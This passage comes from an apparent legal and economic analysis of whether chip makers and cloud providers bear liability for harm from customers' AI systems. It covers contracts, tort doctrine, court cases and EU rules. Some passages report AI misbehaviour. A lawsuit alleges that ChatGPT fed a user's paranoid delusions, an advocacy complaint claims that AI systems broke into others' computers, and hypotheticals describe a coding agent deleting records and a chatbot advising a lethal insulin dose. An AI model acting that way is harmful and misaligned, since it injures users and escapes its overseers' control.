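Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains grew without much shared planning, and that this has led to "assumptions of minimal responsibility". That may well describe the industry as a whole, but the infrastructure providers went further and wrote into their contracts, in very similar words, that they have little responsibility for what customers do.

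### An example: $500 million of harm

Suppose a company pays a cloud provider $2 million a year, and its AI system causes $500 million of harm to strangers. If the contract caps liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, the provider could owe the company at most $2 million, or 0.4% of the harm. If the company had been a customer for only a month, the cap would be about $167,000, or 0.03%.

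The provider owes even that small sum only if the company has a valid claim against it, for example because faulty servers corrupted the company's system. If the servers worked as promised and the company built a dangerous product, the provider owes the company nothing.

The cap does not limit what the provider might owe the strangers, because they never agreed to it. They can sue the provider directly, and if they won, the provider would seek reimbursement under the company's indemnity.

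Suppose a court orders the provider to pay $50 million of the damages and the company to pay the other $450 million. The provider pays the victims its share and then asks the company to reimburse it. If the company is a large bank, it can do so, and the provider loses nothing.

Now suppose the company is a start-up with only $60 million. It owes the victims $450 million and the provider $50 million, and goes bankrupt. If all these claims rank equally, each creditor gets 12 cents on the dollar. The provider gets back $6 million and loses $44 million. The victims get $54 million from the start-up and $50 million from the provider, or $104 million altogether, and never recover the other $396 million. Without the indemnity, the provider would have no claim on the start-up, so the victims would get its whole $60 million and $110 million in total, $6 million more.

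An indemnity is therefore worth most when the customer is rich, but a rich customer already has a strong reason to be careful, because it would have to pay the full $500 million itself. A poor customer's indemnity is worth little, which leaves the provider more exposed. This ought to make providers wary of customers whose systems could do far more damage than they could pay for. A provider could charge these customers more, inspect their work or require them to buy insurance. But the standard terms of AWS and CoreWeave do not require customers to carry insurance against such claims. One explanation is that providers do not expect victims to sue them successfully, in which case a customer's inability to pay would cost them very little.

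### What OpenAI negotiated

A customer that spends billions can get different terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is public because CoreWeave filed it with the US securities regulator, with the commercially sensitive parts blacked out. By September, OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, according to CoreWeave (2025).

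The biggest difference is in when CoreWeave can suspend service. Under its public policy, it can suspend a customer that it believes is breaking the rules. The OpenAI contract does not list suspected misuse as a reason for suspension. It lets CoreWeave suspend service to comply with a court or law enforcement order that expressly requires suspension, or with a binding demand from a regulator. CoreWeave can also suspend service for agreed maintenance, for events beyond its control such as natural disasters, at OpenAI's request, or if OpenAI doesn't pay its bills.

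OpenAI still has to follow an acceptable-use policy attached to the contract. But if OpenAI or its users break the law or the policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is the indemnity, and CoreWeave expressly gave up the right to end the contract over such violations. The parties also left the policy off the list of documents whose serious violation counts as a material breach.

If CoreWeave's engineers came to believe that somebody was using OpenAI's servers to plan an attack on a power grid, they would have to wait for an order before suspending the service, whereas they could cut off an ordinary customer and call the police. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI's service anyway, OpenAI could sue it for breach of contract, and might argue that a deliberate shutdown was wilful misconduct, to which the liability cap does not apply. Telling the police might also break CoreWeave's promise not to disclose OpenAI's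 confidential information except where the law requires it. CoreWeave could still call OpenAI, which would have its own reasons to stop the attack, but that would help less if OpenAI disagreed about the danger.

CoreWeave's engineers would also be unlikely to notice the attack. CoreWeave is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and it may collect only statistics about its own performance, such as uptime and how much capacity is in use. Ordinary customers agree that CoreWeave can read whatever it reasonably believes necessary to enforce its terms or protect the public. OpenAI has good reasons to refuse this, as the data could include its most valuable models and its users' private conversations. But as a result, CoreWeave supervises one of the world's leading AI developers less than it supervises its ordinary customers.

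A developer on a take-or-pay contract keeps paying if it chooses to pause. But if a court or regulator orders CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI, OpenAI does not owe fees for the lost time unless its own breach of contract was the sole cause. CoreWeave would therefore lose those fees if the order was aimed at a model that was dangerous but broke no term of the contract. That gives it a financial reason to hope regulators don't issue such orders.

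CoreWeave gave up its power to stop misuse and got a stronger promise of money in return. OpenAI must cover claims arising from unlawful use or policy violations, with no cap. Both companies also have uncapped liability for gross negligence, breaches of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property, among other things. The contract caps liability for most other claims, but CoreWeave blacked out the figures. If the parties used the usual cap of 12 months of fees, and OpenAI's $22.4 billion of orders ran evenly over five years, the cap would be about $4.5 billion. CoreWeave is already losing money and would struggle to pay that much.

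OpenAI's promise may also have a gap. The parts that CoreWeave left visible refer to infringement, security failures, unlawful use and breaches of the policy, whereas an AWS customer must cover claims about any use. If an OpenAI model caused an accident while OpenAI was following the law and the policy, CoreWeave might not be able to recover its costs. This is uncertain because CoreWeave blacked out the list of claims that OpenAI agreed to cover. The visible wording suggests that the parties were thinking more about misuse than misalignment.

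CoreWeave also accepted more responsibility for its own conduct than it does in its standard terms. It promised to cover claims against OpenAI that arise from CoreWeave's negligence, including claims over deaths and injuries. If CoreWeave carelessly let an intruder into its systems and OpenAI's users sued OpenAI, CoreWeave would pay its share, up to whatever cap applied. Large customers can evidently get providers to accept liability for what the providers do. This contract does not appear to make CoreWeave liable for what OpenAI does, and large customers would have little reason to ask for that, since a provider worried about such liability would want more control over them.

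The duties to warn are also uneven. OpenAI must tell CoreWeave if it expects to become unable to pay its bills in the next four months. It must also report security incidents that affect CoreWeave's systems within 72 hours. The contract's main text does not require it to report that a model has hurt somebody outside the two companies or behaved dangerously in testing. CoreWeave's lenders would certainly care about a warning that OpenAI might not be able to pay. They might care about the other problems too, if they thought an accident could bankrupt OpenAI.

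This is only one contract, and others may differ. CoreWeave's separate master agreement with Meta has its own acceptable-use policy attached. Still, given the OpenAI contract, the broad suspension rights in public terms are not a reliable guide to whether a provider could stop a leading developer. Customers with enough computing power to train the most capable models are also best able to negotiate those rights away.

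### The exception for copyright

Providers accept some liability for third-party claims against their customers, mainly over intellectual property. If somebody sues an AWS customer, alleging that AWS's own services infringe a patent, AWS will defend the customer and pay any judgment, and its liability cap does not apply. Nvidia makes a similar promise for its paid software, but only up to its own cap.

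Since 2023 the biggest cloud companies have also protected customers against copyright claims over what their AI models produce. Microsoft announced in September of that year that it would defend commercial customers against such claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and pay any resulting judgments or settlements. It later extended the promise to customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models through Azure. Google and Amazon have made similar commitments, and Google also covers claims about the data it trained its models on.

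For example, if an illustrator sued an advertising agency for copying a drawing in a poster made with Copilot, Microsoft would defend the agency and pay if the illustrator won. But the agency must have left Microsoft's content filters on and must not have been trying to copy the drawing. Customers who build products on Azure have to take further precautions, such as instructing the model not to reproduce protected work and testing whether the instruction works. Google excludes customers who infringe deliberately, and Amazon excludes those who switch off its filters or enter infringing material themselves.

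The promises generally cover the provider's own products. Customers can also rent other developers' models through Amazon's Bedrock service, under different terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms, under which the customer deals with Anthropic and must follow its usage policy. Amazon is paid for the computing in both cases, but takes on more of the legal risk when it also built the model.

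These commitments show that a provider can take responsibility for what its customers' AI produces without going out of business. If Microsoft has to pay when Copilot copies a drawing, it has a reason to make filters that work, and the customer has a reason to leave them on. Microsoft voluntarily adopted roughly what a sensible liability rule would require.

Microsoft made the promise partly to sell its products. It acknowledged at the time that companies were reluctant to use AI tools that might get them sued. The promise may also have been fairly cheap. A copyright owner who dislikes what a model produces would often sue the company that built it anyway, so covering the customer as well adds less to the cost than it might seem. The likely losses are easier to estimate, too. In the United States, a copyright owner who asks for statutory damages, which do not require proof of financial loss,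 can get at most $150,000 for each work infringed.

Providers do not accept liability for everything they control. AWS controls its video services, but in February 2026 it stopped covering customers against patent claims over codecs, the methods used to compress audio and video. The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers* reported that the change affected six services and followed failed negotiations with patent holders, whose fees AWS considered unreasonable. Nvidia also excludes codecs from its indemnity. AWS presumably had as much control over its software after the negotiations as before, but the likely cost of covering customers had risen and AWS no longer wanted to pay it.

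Google will defend a customer whose AI-written brochure copies a photograph, but it now expects customers to cover Google's costs if they break its rules with an AI agent and somebody sues. Agents can cause many more kinds of damage than copying, and the potential cost is harder to estimate in advance.

A company selling a medical chatbot would presumably want a promise like Microsoft's covering injuries, and a provider that built the underlying model could attach similar conditions, such as leaving its safety filters on. None of the providers' standard terms described here includes such a promise. A provider can estimate what a copied drawing might cost it, but nobody can put a maximum on the cost of a model helping an attacker shut down a hospital.

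## Can someone harmed by AI sue the chip maker or the cloud provider?

A patient misdiagnosed by an AI tool can sue the cloud provider and the chip maker as well as the hospital. They can seek compensation for the whole loss, because liability caps do not bind people outside the contract, but winning is much harder. In the United States, such a claim would usually fall under tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. Each state has its own tort law, which judges have mostly developed case by case.

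No court appears to have ordered a chip maker or cloud provider to pay for harm done by a customer's AI system on grounds of negligence, strict liability, or aiding and abetting. A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. Aiding and abetting means knowingly helping someone else do wrong.

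### Negligence

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that companies owe a duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with that person. A claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. They think the developers of the most capable models already face considerable liability on this basis. They leave chip makers and cloud providers to later work, and the case gets weaker further up the supply chain.

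Suppose attackers use an AI model to cut off a city's electricity, and a patient on a home ventilator dies. The family could accuse the developer of releasing the model without checking whether it would help with such an attack. The developer might blame the attackers, since courts often excuse a defendant when somebody else's crime was unforeseeable. But that defense is weak when AI companies have themselves warned about cyberattacks.

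To win against Nvidia, the family would have to name something a careful chip seller would have done differently. Nvidia sold general-purpose processors to a cloud company, perhaps two years earlier, and could neither see nor stop what ran on them. It could have refused the sale, but it had no reason to suspect the buyer. The attackers could also have run the same model on another company's chips, so refusing probably would not have saved the patient.

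The cloud provider is easier to blame, because it was collecting fees during the attack and could have switched off the servers. If the police had warned it about the account and it had done nothing for a week, a jury might well find it careless. Without a warning, the family would face the general rule that nobody has to control another person's behaviour unless the two have a special relationship. The provider could also argue that it had no way of knowing. That defence would be especially strong for CoreWeave if the customer were OpenAI, because their contract keeps CoreWeave out of OpenAI's data. The family might reply that signing such a contract was itself careless, but no court seems to have considered that argument.

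It is harder to sue for negligence over lost money than over a physical injury. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses against a company that had no dealings with the victim. This could block claims by the pensioners in the earlier voice-imitation scam example, who lost their savings but weren't physically injured. Victims may also never find out which model the scammer used, let alone whose servers it ran on.

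The answer may well vary by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare AI misuse with mass shootings, where some state courts have been much more willing than others to hear claims against gun makers.

### Defective products

One kind of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that building frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but judges rarely add to the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. The argument is even harder to make against chip makers, because their products also run video games and weather forecasts, and courts usually don't apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer that has already sold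 the dangerous object.

Another kind covers defective products. Broadly, a seller must pay if its product was defective and the defect hurt somebody, though many states mix strict liability with something closer to negligence. A GPU is plainly a product. If a faulty batch of Nvidia GPUs made undetected arithmetic errors that caused a hospital's software to give a patient ten times the right dose of a drug, the patient could sue Nvidia.

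Product liability traditionally covers goods rather than services, so it applies less easily to rented computing. It applies no more easily to a GPU that does what its maker promised, because that GPU isn't defective, even if it is running a dangerous model. The maker can also rely on a rule that protects suppliers of parts.

### The component supplier rule

In 1996 McArthur Davis, who worked at a microwave oven factory in Memphis, reached into a metal press to clear some scrap. A colleague restarted the line and the press crushed Davis's hand. Komatsu, which made the press, had fitted it with a light curtain, a device that stops the machine when anything breaks an infrared beam. But the factory's layout put a robot in the way of the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off.

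Davis sued Komatsu, and a federal appeals court asked the state's highest court whether Tennessee protects component makers in such cases. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Supreme Court of Tennessee answered that it does. It adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Restatements are summaries of American law by a body of judges, lawyers and academics, and they bind a state's courts only if those courts adopt them. Under section 5, the seller of a component must pay for harm done by the finished product if either:

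- the component was itself defective and caused the harm; or
- the seller substantially took part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The Tennessee judges found that every court that had considered the question had adopted the rule in some form. California, where many AI developers are based, has a standard jury instruction on it, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

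Judges defend the rule mainly by pointing to what a supplier can be expected to know. If Komatsu were liable for harm in every factory that used its presses, it would have to hire experts to check its customers' designs. Nvidia could make the same argument about the hospitals, banks and game studios that use its chips. The argument is less convincing for the few leading AI developers that buy so much from Nvidia, because it could afford to scrutinise a handful of companies closely.

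Component makers still have to warn buyers about the dangers of the component itself, but normally not about dangers that arise only when an expert buyer builds it into something else. *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes an exception that the US Supreme Court made for ships in 2019. Manufacturers had sold the navy pumps and turbines that needed asbestos parts or insulation to work as intended, and the court held that the manufacturers could have a duty to warn about the asbestos. That ruling covers only maritime law, and a GPU does not need a dangerous model to work.

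### Engineers who help to build the cluster

A training cluster is a set of GPUs, often many thousands, wired together to work on one model. Suppliers often do more than deliver the hardware, and their engineers may help a customer choose it, connect it and make the customer's software run faster. Whether this help counts as substantially taking part in the product's design depends on what the engineers do.

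In the examples given for section 5, a supplier takes part if the manufacturer invites it to design a component specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product so that the component fits. It also takes part if it plays a substantial role in deciding which component would serve best. Building a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough on its own.

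A Texas case shows how much help a supplier can give without crossing that line. Shannon Henry was injured at an Alcoa aluminium plant when a machine that winds up scrap metal started at full speed instead of slowly. Toshiba made the inverter that controlled the motor. Alcoa, or its contractor, designed the control panel, in which a single faulty switch could send the signal for high speed. A jury awarded the Henrys $430,610. The Henrys argued that Toshiba had taken part in the design by supplying a 46-page manual with wiring instructions and a telephone number for questions. In *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, the Texas Court of Appeals held that this was not enough, because Toshiba had no say in how Alcoa built its system.

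A chip maker that publishes a recommended cluster layout and answers support calls is in much the same position as Toshiba. But suppose its engineers spend six months at a developer's offices, choosing the processors, designing the network and rewriting the training software to run twice as fast. The developer then releases a chatbot that tells a diabetic user to take a lethal dose of insulin.

The engineers helped to design the cluster, but the product that killed somebody is the chatbot. The cluster is equipment used to make the chatbot, much as a welding robot is used to make cars. The family would also have to show that integrating the chips made the chatbot defective. The chatbot probably gave bad advice because of its training data, its training method or the developer's haste to release it, and it would have given the same advice if the developer had trained it on another company's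 chips.

The answer could change if the engineers influenced how the model behaved, for example by selecting its training data or removing a safety filter because it slowed down the answers. They would then have helped to design the chatbot. Nvidia publishes its own models for others to build on, so its staff could plausibly do this kind of work.

### The case against Google

No US court has come closer to applying these rules to a computing supplier than the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google.

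Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The judge let Garcia pursue the argument that Google was a component manufacturer that had substantially taken part in integrating its models into the app. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied the AI chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product".

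Garcia's lawyer told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google could be liable for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. The ruling did not go that far. In Garcia's account, Google did much more than rent out chips. Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that they first built the app's underlying model there. She also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's model and brought the founders back. The ruling treated Google's AI technology as the component, and the cloud chips helped to show how closely Google had worked on the app. A plaintiff who could point only to rented chips would have a much weaker case.

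Google's spokesperson told Law360 that the company did not create, design or manage Character.AI's app "or any component part of ...". Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the dispute.

### Knowingly helping somebody else

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. For this claim, a plaintiff must show that someone else did wrong, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant substantially helped. Carelessness about warning signs does not count as knowledge, and routine banking and other standard business services do not normally count as substantial help.

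The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a U.S. antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to stop it.

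The court unanimously rejected the claim. A company aids and abets only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrongful act to help it succeed. The platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used them to plan the attack. The family also could not identify any duty to cut off customers who use a communication service for illegal ends. The judges worried that a looser test would make phone and email companies liable for their users' crimes.

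Taamneh interprets one federal statute, so state courts need not follow it in ordinary injury cases, but the judges drew on general tort principles and other courts have borrowed their reasoning. A cloud provider that rents standard servers through a website to anyone with a credit card is in much the same position as Twitter was in Taamneh. But in Garcia's case, the judge distinguished Taamneh on the ground that Google's services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had adapted them to Character.AI's needs. Most contracts for big training clusters, which serve the largest AI customers, are also limited to sophisticated buyers and adapted to their needs.

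The plaintiff would still have to prove that the supplier knew the product was defective. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its own chatbot models. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not yet consider steps Google or Character.AI later took to fix the problem, which might have weakened the inference that Google knew the app was defective. Knowledge would be much harder to prove against CoreWeave, because it never built OpenAI's models.

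A test based on actual knowledge gives cloud providers a reason not to inspect their customers' work. A provider that looks and finds something alarming has to act or risk being accused of knowingly helping, while one that never looks can honestly deny that it knew. A contract that keeps the provider out of the customer's data therefore protects both companies.

### Copyright and the internet provider

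In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it even harder to hold a general service responsible for its users' copyright infringement. The case involved Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, Cox received 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to music piracy. Sony and other record companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. They pointed out that in the same period Cox had disconnected 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy identified.

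In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict against Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, for example by advertising its software as a tool for piracy, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

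If a cloud provider learns that a customer is training a model on millions of pirated books, it can probably keep renting out the GPUs under Cox, because it hasn't encouraged the piracy and GPUs have plenty of lawful uses. Even a cluster custom-built for that customer would not be tailored to infringement in the court's sense, since the customer could train on licensed books instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule too generous. Under it, she wrote, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom another company had cut off for years of piracy, without being liable. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a further ground for liability, and would have inferred intent where a supplier is certain, or practically certain, of what will follow. Someone could then be liable for handing a gun to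 a person they know will shoot someone with it. The court had decided in 2025, when Mexico sued American gun makers, that knowing some guns will end up with criminals is not enough. On that reasoning, Nvidia would not be liable for misuse merely because it knows that some of its customers' customers must be fraudsters.

The ruling leaves open vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it could have supervised and stopped. A lower court had rejected a vicarious liability claim against Cox because Cox did not benefit directly from the piracy. A cloud provider that bills by the hour earns more when a customer trains for longer on pirated books. But it would earn the same from an hour of lawful training, so a court might well reject a vicarious liability claim against the provider too.

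### Could Section 230 protect a host?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone libelled in a letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if a user posts the same letter on a web forum, the victim can usually sue only the user.

Section 230 is a US law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. It covers services that give many users access to a server, which seems to include cloud providers. It doesn't cover selling hardware, so Nvidia could not use it as a defense in a lawsuit about chips. A chatbot's developer may struggle to use it, because the developer built the system that produced the words. The cloud provider hosting the chatbot has a stronger defense, since it had no part in writing them.

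Even so, Section 230 protects the host only if the claim treats it as a publisher. It probably applies if a victim sues a cloud provider for hosting a website full of fake nude images. It probably doesn't if the victim sues because the provider rented 500 GPUs to a man with a stolen passport without checking who he was, since that complaint is about how the provider chose its customer. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 2023 when it held that Section 230 did not protect Salesforce, which had sold customised business software to Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking. The plaintiffs had accused Salesforce of knowingly helping Backpage's business, not of publishing the adverts.

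Courts often split a case along these lines. In the social media addiction litigation, a federal court in California allowed some product claims and dismissed others in its *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*. The Supreme Court could have clarified Section 230 in a companion case to Taamneh but decided that case on other grounds, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reported. Section 230 does not apply to copyright claims.

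### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses, and a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

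The claimant still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. When deciding this, courts consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A judge can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. That could help claimants greatly, since few could afford to analyze an AI model.

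Makers of components are liable too, but only if their component was defective and made the finished product defective. They also have a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. Nvidia would therefore be liable if a faulty chip made a home robot defective, but not if the chip worked properly and the robot's model was badly trained.

A component can also be a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. Suppose the robot depends on a model in a data centre, the data centre fails, and the robot drops a kettle of boiling water on a child. The robot's manufacturer would probably be liable, because a safe robot should stop when it loses its connection. It is less clear whether the family could also claim against the cloud provider. The directive's preamble gives live traffic data for a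 navigation system as an example of a related service, and excludes internet access. Rented computing seems to fall between these two examples.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulators enforce, places very few obligations on companies that only supply computing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research project that Microsoft funds, describes the Act as aimed at those who develop, deploy and use AI. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations could pose systemic risks. The developer has to notify the European Commission of such a model, but the cloud provider does not, even though it can see how many GPUs it is renting out.

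The Act requires companies that supply tools, services or components for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and help they will provide. That might include a cloud provider, though the main rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more duties under the Act because they also develop models.

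### Who is being sued?

People who say that AI has harmed them are mostly suing developers. Bernard and Hendrix counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Those claims would be hard to extend to a company that rented OpenAI its servers and made no promises to the public. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI separately on 16 November, accusing it of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

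The lawsuit closest to the subject of catastrophic risk also targets AI developers rather than their suppliers. In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies are building systems they cannot control, and that these systems have already broken into other people's computers. They are seeking a court order, not damages. Google and SpaceX also own AI infrastructure, but the groups are suing both as developers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave are not defendants, but they could still lose money if the groups won, because an order restricting the training of new models would reduce demand for chips.

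Microsoft has been sued alongside OpenAI in some cases. In December 2023 The New York Times sued both for copying its articles to train AI models, alleging among other things that Microsoft had built a special supercomputer for OpenAI's training. In April 2025 a judge allowed claims that the two companies had contributed to infringement by users of their products to proceed. Cox, decided a year later, makes such claims harder to win, but it does not protect Microsoft from the allegation that it copied the articles itself.

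In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the son's paranoid delusions about her, and that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The claim against Microsoft depends on its role in approving the release, which an ordinary cloud provider would not have.

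Nvidia is a defendant in several copyright cases because it also builds AI models. Abdi Nazemian, Susan Orlean and other authors have been suing it since March 2024, alleging that it used pirated books for training. Nvidia argues that training on books is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. On 23 November 2026 the judge allowed the authors to expand their complaint. *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new version alleges Nvidia's file-sharing tools also uploaded pirated books to other people, and that Nvidia shared 250 million pages with the software company Adobe. If that is true, Nvidia broke the law itself, so the rules that protect suppliers are irrelevant.

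Jamendo, a music company, accuses Nvidia of training audio models on songs licensed only for non-commercial use. It dropped its first lawsuit in October and filed a new one three days later, as PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026) reported. A group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, tried to sue Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and three other companies in a single case, but a judge ruled that they must sue separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

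| Lawsuit | Infrastructure provider sued | Main allegation against it | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Google | Supplied AI technology and cloud chips for a dangerous app | Settlement agreed, January 2026 |
| New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft | Copied articles and contributed to copying by others | Main claims allowed to proceed, April 2025 |
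| Estate of Suzanne Adams | Microsoft | Approved a model's release after shortened testing | Filed December 2025 |
| Nazemian v. Nvidia | Nvidia | Copied and shared pirated books | Complaint expanded, November 2026 |
| Jamendo v. Nvidia | Nvidia | Trained audio models on music without permission | Refiled October 2026 |
| Advocacy groups' unfair competition case | Google and SpaceX | Develop AI that they cannot control | Filed November 2026 |

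Plaintiffs may be leaving the suppliers out partly because they don't yet need them. OpenAI and Google can pay large awards, and adding a cloud provider would mean proving a harder case against another team of expensive lawyers. That could change if the developer had little money or the harm were enormous. The advocacy groups point out that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

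In some US states, a company that shares the blame for an injury may have to pay whatever the other defendants can't. In the earlier example of the start-up with $60 million, the cloud provider's share of the $500 million of harm was $50 million. If the provider also had to cover the start-up's shortfall, it could owe $440 million, or 220 years of the start-up's fees.

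## When does it make economic sense for a supplier to pay for a customer's harm?

If the law made cloud providers pay damages that a bankrupt customer could not pay, it would help the victims. But it would prevent harm only if the providers could reduce the risk from their customers beforehand, and if nobody else could do so more cheaply.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the least-cost avoider pay for the harm, meaning the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

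Suppose the man who rented 500 GPUs with a stolen passport uses them to write scam messages with a free model he downloaded. The cloud provider is probably the least-cost avoider, because it could have checked the passport for a few dollars. The model's developer has never dealt with him, and each recipient would have to work out that the messages were fake. If a coding agent deletes an honest customer's records, the least-cost avoider is probably the developer, which can retrain the model once for everybody, while the cloud provider would not know that anything had gone wrong.

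It is often unclear who should pay for a harm, because several parties could have prevented it. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have asked a doctor. They suggest looking first to developers and deployers when a system fails unpredictably, and to the user when somebody misuses it on purpose. They suggest that everyone in the production chain might be liable only when the material is harmful in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse. They also warn that rules applied further upstream are worse at separating harmful uses from legitimate ones, because the same capability that writes phishing emails also writes ordinary marketing copy.

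Another weakness of the principle is that it can assign liability to someone who can't be made to pay. The scammer could have prevented the scam at no cost, but holding him liable will not change much if he lives abroad or has spent the money.

### When it makes no difference who pays

Under some conditions, the law can make anyone in the supply chain pay for harm and get the same result, as the economist Koichi Hamada explained in 1976. Suppose a developer rents a cluster for $100 million a year, and its model does an average of $5 million of harm a year to strangers. If the law makes the developer pay for the harm, its total cost is $105 million. If the cloud provider has to pay instead, it raises the rent to $105 million, and the developer's total cost is the same.

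The developer would also take the same safety measures whether it or the provider were liable. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the harm by $3 million a year. If the developer were liable, it would run the test. If the provider were liable, it could offer $2 million off the rent to any developer that ran the test, and the developer would accept.

This works only if both companies know the risk, both can pay, and the provider can tell whether the developer ran the test. If those conditions hold, there is no economic case for suing the supplier, and doing so adds lawyers' fees. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products such as guns and cars, whose users can injure other people. They found that users who can pay in full for the harm should be solely liable, because they will then take care, buy products with the right safety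 features, and not buy too many.

Indemnities like the one in AWS's standard agreement can produce the same result without any change in price. If a new law made AWS liable for what its customers' AI systems did, very little would change for a customer as rich as a large bank, because AWS could recover the money from the bank under the indemnity.

It can make economic sense for a supplier to pay for a customer's harm even if the victims are not part of the deal, but someone in the supply chain has to compensate them in full.

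### Customers who cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this makes companies less careful. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if they had caused only $30,000 of harm, so the other $70,000 gives them no added reason to be careful.

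Suppose a developer spends *x* on safety, the chance of an accident is then *p(x)*, and an accident does harm *L*. The cost to society is

x + p(x) × L

Another dollar of safety spending is worthwhile as long as it cuts expected harm by more than a dollar. But a developer with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only what it has. Its own cost is roughly

x + p(x) × y

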